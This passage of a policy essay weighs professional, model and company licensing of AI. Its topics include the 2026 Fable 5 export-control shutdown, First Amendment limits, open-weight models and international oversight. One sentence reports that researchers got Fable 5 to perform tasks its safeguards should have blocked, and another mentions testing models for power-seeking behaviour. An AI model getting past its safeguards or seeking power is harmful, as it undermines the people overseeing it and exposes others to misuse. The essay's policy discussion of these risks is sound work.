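Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. A license that applied only to people who write code would no longer cover most of that work.

The final-approval rule that Sharma takes from the Hyatt Regency case would make the person who signs responsible for the parts an AI wrote as well. This might make enforcement easier, since the board could concentrate on the people who sign. But nobody can read code as fast as Claude writes it, so the signer would have to rely on tests and probably on other AI systems to review the work. The board would then have to decide how much checking was enough, which would depend more on the developer's whole process than on one engineer's skill. That would make the professional license more like the company audits that Ball recommends.

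Automation also weakens engineers' power to refuse work, because that power depends on any replacement having a license to lose, and an AI system has no license. If AI can do most of a project, only the person who signs off on it can stop it, and the company chooses that person.

### The restrictions of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The president's June 2 order instead set up a voluntary review and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

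The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that technology executives helped delay the order and that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. It says the order is unlikely to change much in practice. Ball recalled in Hyperdimensional that he had argued from the start that the order amounted to licensing.

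On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for nineteen days.

The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Fable 5 to perform tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown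 and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) notes that officials disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

Anthropic got its model back on July 1 through a private settlement. It agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The Commerce Department often explains such restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but this agreement gave the next developer no clear guidance.

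The next developer was OpenAI, which on June 26 released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a general release. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but they declined to publish it.

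The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The liberal think tank accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress, which would let a president approve one company's model and hold back a rival's. There were grounds for this concern because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but without published criteria Anthropic had no good way to find out.

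The episode is also relevant to capture. Under the June order, developers and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, but the order doesn't define the term. It also directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers, and mentions no other group. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that large companies may prefer such an arrangement to a statute if they are confident of their influence over the White House. This could help explain why a company would publicly oppose mandatory approval but cooperate with an informal version.

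The summer offers fairly clear evidence about a license run by the executive. The government could stop a release within hours, so it was not too slow in the way Sharma feared. It was fast largely because it had no procedure to follow. The companies had no published standard to meet, and they got permission for their releases by negotiating with officials.

The events are much weaker evidence about a license created by statute. The Atlantic Council would require public criteria, advance notice, a right of appeal and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before officials could suspend a model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The expiry rule would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, but Anthropic could have contested the finding. Nobody has tried such a system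 for AI models, so the summer's events can't show whether its regulators would resist capture or have the skill to test models. There is also no public evidence that either restriction prevented an attack.

### The First Amendment

Each kind of license would also face a free speech challenge. A model license could count as a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. In the 1990s, the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing his encryption program, and a federal district court agreed that the rule restrained his speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

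Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a model license could survive a First Amendment challenge. Both work for AI safety organizations, and they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI strong protection. They expect the First Amendment to cover the algorithms used in training, which engineers read and discuss, and the text that people use models to write. They think it probably doesn't cover a model's parameters, because these are instructions to a machine that no person can read as an argument.

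Even where speech is involved, courts allow licensing if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. A statute could meet those conditions, but a framework that outsiders cannot read would struggle to meet the requirement for clear standards. To challenge it on these grounds, a developer would first have to persuade a judge that a supposedly voluntary program was really a license.

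The legal standard may also depend on what the safety test measures. Mark and Scher argue that a test for behavior such as seeking power is aimed at conduct, so a court might require only an important government interest. A test for whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon looks more like a rule about content, so the government would face strict scrutiny and have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government could still win, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution.

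The objection to professional licenses became stronger on March 31, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled 8–1 that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint and was subject to strict scrutiny. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the majority rejected Colorado's argument that it was only regulating professional conduct. According to Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, the decision greatly reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what professionals may say.

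The reply is that most of an AI engineer's work isn't speech in this sense. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said the ruling applied only to treatments consisting solely of speech. Chiles already had a license and was challenging a limit on what she could say to clients, not the requirement to get a license (Barnett and Blackman 2026, reproducing *Chiles v. Salazar*). A rule that engineers must test a hospital tool on patients from another hospital has nothing to do with anyone's message, so it should be fairly safe.

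The ethical standards in Sharma's proposal are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. She wants the profession to stop engineers from training chatbots on forums full of bigotry, and a court could see such a rule as punishing an engineer for the opinions in a chatbot's output. The board would have a much harder time defending a ban on building chatbots that produce offensive opinions than a requirement to test for specific harms, such as whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to some groups of patients.

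## Foreign developers and open models

Sharma's proposed federal board would license AI engineers, much as the federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. But it would have no direct authority over an engineer in Beijing or London, even though AI developed there can be used in the United States. Sharma does not discuss foreign engineers.

### Reaching engineers and companies abroad

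Congress could require an engineer with an American license to approve any commercial AI product sold in the United States, wherever the rest of the team worked. Similarly, a radiologist overseas who reads scans for an Ohio hospital generally needs an Ohio license. A London company could send one of its engineers to take the American exam. The board would struggle to collect a fine from someone in Beijing, but it could revoke the license, and the company would lose its American sales until it found another licensed engineer. But a foreign developer might pay an American engineer to approve work the engineer had barely seen.

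The alternative is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's licenses. The Washington Accord of 1989 already provides this for engineering degrees. Under it, the bodies that accredit engineering programs in the United States, Britain, China and other countries treat one another's programs as equivalent. But a degree meets only the educational requirement, and each country still decides who may practice. For AI engineers, other countries would first have to create their own licenses, and the American board would have to trust foreign boards to discipline their members, which is plausible with Britain but hard to imagine with China.

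A model or company license could also be a condition of selling to Americans. In addition, the government can block exports of advanced chips to developers who don't comply. These controls can slow down a foreign developer that has no American customers, which a professional license could not do.

### A global regulator

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for global AI rules. He thought American influence over the chip supply could get other countries to join. Six days later he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international authority that would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment.

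Governments would be reluctant to let international inspectors into their leading labs, where the inspectors could learn how to build the models. To avoid this problem, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not firms or models. Each country's regulator would apply the agreed standards to its developers, and the organization would check that it did. International bodies for aviation and shipping already work roughly this way.

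Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. They might have to enforce these bans to keep their own certification. This condition addresses the reason sanctions usually weaken, which is that each country would like the others to bear the cost. A country that kept trading with an outsider would risk its own access to the market.

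The import ban would be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a part. Chip restrictions are easier to check. The scheme also leaves out AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes. It can't start until enough countries agree on minimum standards, and Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group.

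A body like this could also help Sharma's proposal. The aviation treaty requires countries to recognize one another's pilot licenses on international flights if those licenses meet agreed minimum standards. An international AI organization could set minimum standards for engineers as well as for developers.

### What the Fable 5 order did abroad

The order of June 12, 2026 showed that the United States can block foreign access to an AI model without any international body. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that it was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. It covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting Fable 5 down for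 everyone, both in the United States and abroad.

The government could do this because an American company controlled the servers. It could not have switched off a foreign developer's model in the same way, or a model that people had already downloaded. A professional license would not have protected Anthropic's foreign employees either, because the order was based on nationality, regardless of qualifications.

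### The case for open development

An examiner has good reason to be stricter with a developer that wants to publish its model than with one that will keep it on its own servers, because nobody can recall parameters once they have been downloaded. Critics fear that in practice the most capable models would never be open.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer could therefore meet a strict safety requirement only by keeping the model and selling restricted access to it. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. Howard thinks this imbalance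 would be more dangerous than open release if AI became as powerful as licensing advocates expect. Others would try to steal the models, train their own or take over the institutions that controlled the models, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

He would instead regulate how AI is used. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks beforehand. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous germ, he thinks the government should secure the printers. He considers that a smaller job than controlling the world's computers. Experts everywhere could use open models to find threats and defend against them.

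Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing could not be enforced without extraordinary surveillance and international cooperation, because training costs fall too quickly. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, a leading open model in 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. They argued that licensing would delay unlicensed developers by a few years at most. It would also leave thousands of products dependent on a few models, so one security flaw could affect them all, or one hiring model could reject the same applicant everywhere it was used.

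The complaints that a license can't be enforced and that it would concentrate the industry can both be true if law-abiding companies obey the license and others ignore it, or if it binds American developers but not Chinese ones.

Supporters of model licensing can reply that a threshold would leave most open development alone, and that openness protects ordinary software better than it protects models. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, the maintainers can publish a repair and most users will want to install it. A person who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a safeguard, and Sharma notes that people already strip the safeguards from open models. Waiting to release a model openly also keeps more options available, because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back an open one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that open models carry risks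 and need guardrails.

Howard's concern about power is harder to answer. Licensing would give the government some control over the companies with the best models, but it would not widen access to those models. An agency could reduce the imbalance by giving independent researchers full access to models it had kept from general release, though the agency would still choose the researchers.

### How much time a license buys

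The delay is now much shorter than a few years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the leading open-weight models' scores on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be longer.

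Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score when it launched, three days before the government's order. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters became public on November 4, scores higher than Fable 5 did. Less than five months after the order, foreigners could therefore download a model that was better, on this general measure, than the one Washington had tried to keep from them. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, and the index does not measure that skill separately, so Kimi may still be less dangerous than Fable 5.

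A few months could be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws in their software. The same time would help much less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

The ranking also strengthens the case against licensing open releases in one country alone. An American licensing requirement could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but it could not have stopped Kimi's developer from publishing a better model. American researchers and start-ups that wanted an open model would then have depended more on Chinese ones.

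### Sharma's exemption for open-source work

Sharma's proposal would exempt much of this work from licensing. Her research exemption also covers "diffuse open-source communities," which she says are not building systems for the public. But she also imagines the profession banning the open release of highly capable models, even at a company like Meta.

The two positions are consistent if the exemption depends on who is doing the work. Meta's engineers build models for a company, and Sharma suspects that Meta published its models as a calculated business move. These engineers would need licenses and would have to obey the ban, while a volunteer improving a free tool would not.

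But the ban would then cover only part of the danger it was meant to prevent. A university or a group of volunteers could publish an equally capable model without breaking any professional rule, and the copies would be just as hard to recall. The board could close this gap by limiting the exemption to models below some level of capability, but it would then have to choose a threshold, with the problems Sharma sees in thresholds. She accepts that other regulation of research and open-source work "may be warranted." A model license for the most capable open releases would suit that role because it would apply no matter who built the model.

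Sharma's reason for exempting open-source work is also weak, because that work often reaches the public. Clearview's founder relied on it, and Sharma warns that small businesses reuse open models but can't afford the expertise to do so responsibly. A better reason is that someone who publishes a general tool can't foresee every use, while the engineer who turns it into a product knows what the product is for. Her license would apply to that engineer.

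### A start-up that adapts a Chinese model

In an invented example, five people in Ohio download a Chinese open-weight model, train it further on one hospital's records, and sell it to other hospitals to sort emergency patients by urgency. They test it only on the first hospital's patients. Nurses at one of the buyers describe symptoms differently, and the tool ranks some heart attacks as minor complaints.

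Professional licensing would apply directly to the start-up. Whoever adapted the model would need a license, and if none of the five had one, they would have to hire someone who did. Selling the tool without testing it at another hospital would probably break the profession's standards. The board could suspend the engineer who approved it, and an injured patient could sue for malpractice.

Suppose a start-up in Ohio builds a tool on a free model from a Chinese developer. The license requirement would not cover the developer's engineers, who gave the model away and sold nothing in the United States. Sharma's final-approval rule would then be hard to apply, because nobody at the start-up knows what data the developer used. A strict reading of the rule would stop the start-up from using almost any outside model. The licensing board could instead make the engineer who approves the finished tool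 responsible for testing it thoroughly, but then no licensed engineer would be responsible for a hidden flaw that good tests missed.

A model license would do little here. The Chinese developer did not need the U.S. government's permission to publish at home. Congress could forbid American firms to use unlicensed models, which would cover the start-up, but the ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the file. The start-up's own training would use too little computing power to reach a licensing threshold. If the law treated the adapted model as a new frontier model, examiners would test whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not how it ranks heart attacks.

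A company license would not cover the start-up, because its spending and revenue are tiny. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing "especially insufficient" if it applies only to efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, as Altman proposed.

The professional license works best in this case, but it may not be the only protection. The Food and Drug Administration might review the tool as a medical device, which is the kind of regulation by use that Howard prefers. The license would add more protection for products that no agency approves in advance, such as software that screens job applicants.

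### A dangerous model that stays inside the lab

In the reverse case, also hypothetical, a large American lab trains a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The lab doesn't release the model, but its staff use it every day to speed up their research.

A deployment license would not apply until the lab wanted to release the model. It might make matters worse, because a lab that expected a difficult examination would have a reason to keep the model internal for longer. A development license would apply before training began, when there was no model to test, but examiners could still require the lab to protect against theft and to stop and report if it found dangerous abilities during training.

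A company license would give the government the most control. Officials could inspect a licensed lab regardless of what it was building, and close it if it refused to cooperate. But a small lab with the same model could still fall below the threshold for needing a license.

Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does harm only when someone uses it. In this example, the lab's own staff are using it, and a thief could too. Howard warns about insiders with full access and about rivals who would use bribery or blackmail to get it, and both are good reasons to worry about this lab. He thinks licensing would produce more labs like it. That is a fair objection to a license that covers only release, but commercial secrecy can keep a model inside a lab even without a license.

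A professional license might not apply, because the company could call the project research until it decided to sell the model. If the board agreed, nobody on the project would need a license, and the profession's standards would not bind them.

The board could avoid this by treating any training at a company that sells AI as professional practice, while still exempting universities. Engineers could then refuse to begin training without proper security, and report colleagues who went ahead. That would be valuable because outsiders seldom know what a lab is training. Malpractice liability would add little until the model had injured someone who could trace the harm to the lab.

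If the same lab were in Beijing and sold nothing to Americans, none of these American licenses would apply to it. The US government could restrict the lab's supply of chips. An international certification scheme would help only if China had joined or if the threat of losing trade could persuade it to join.
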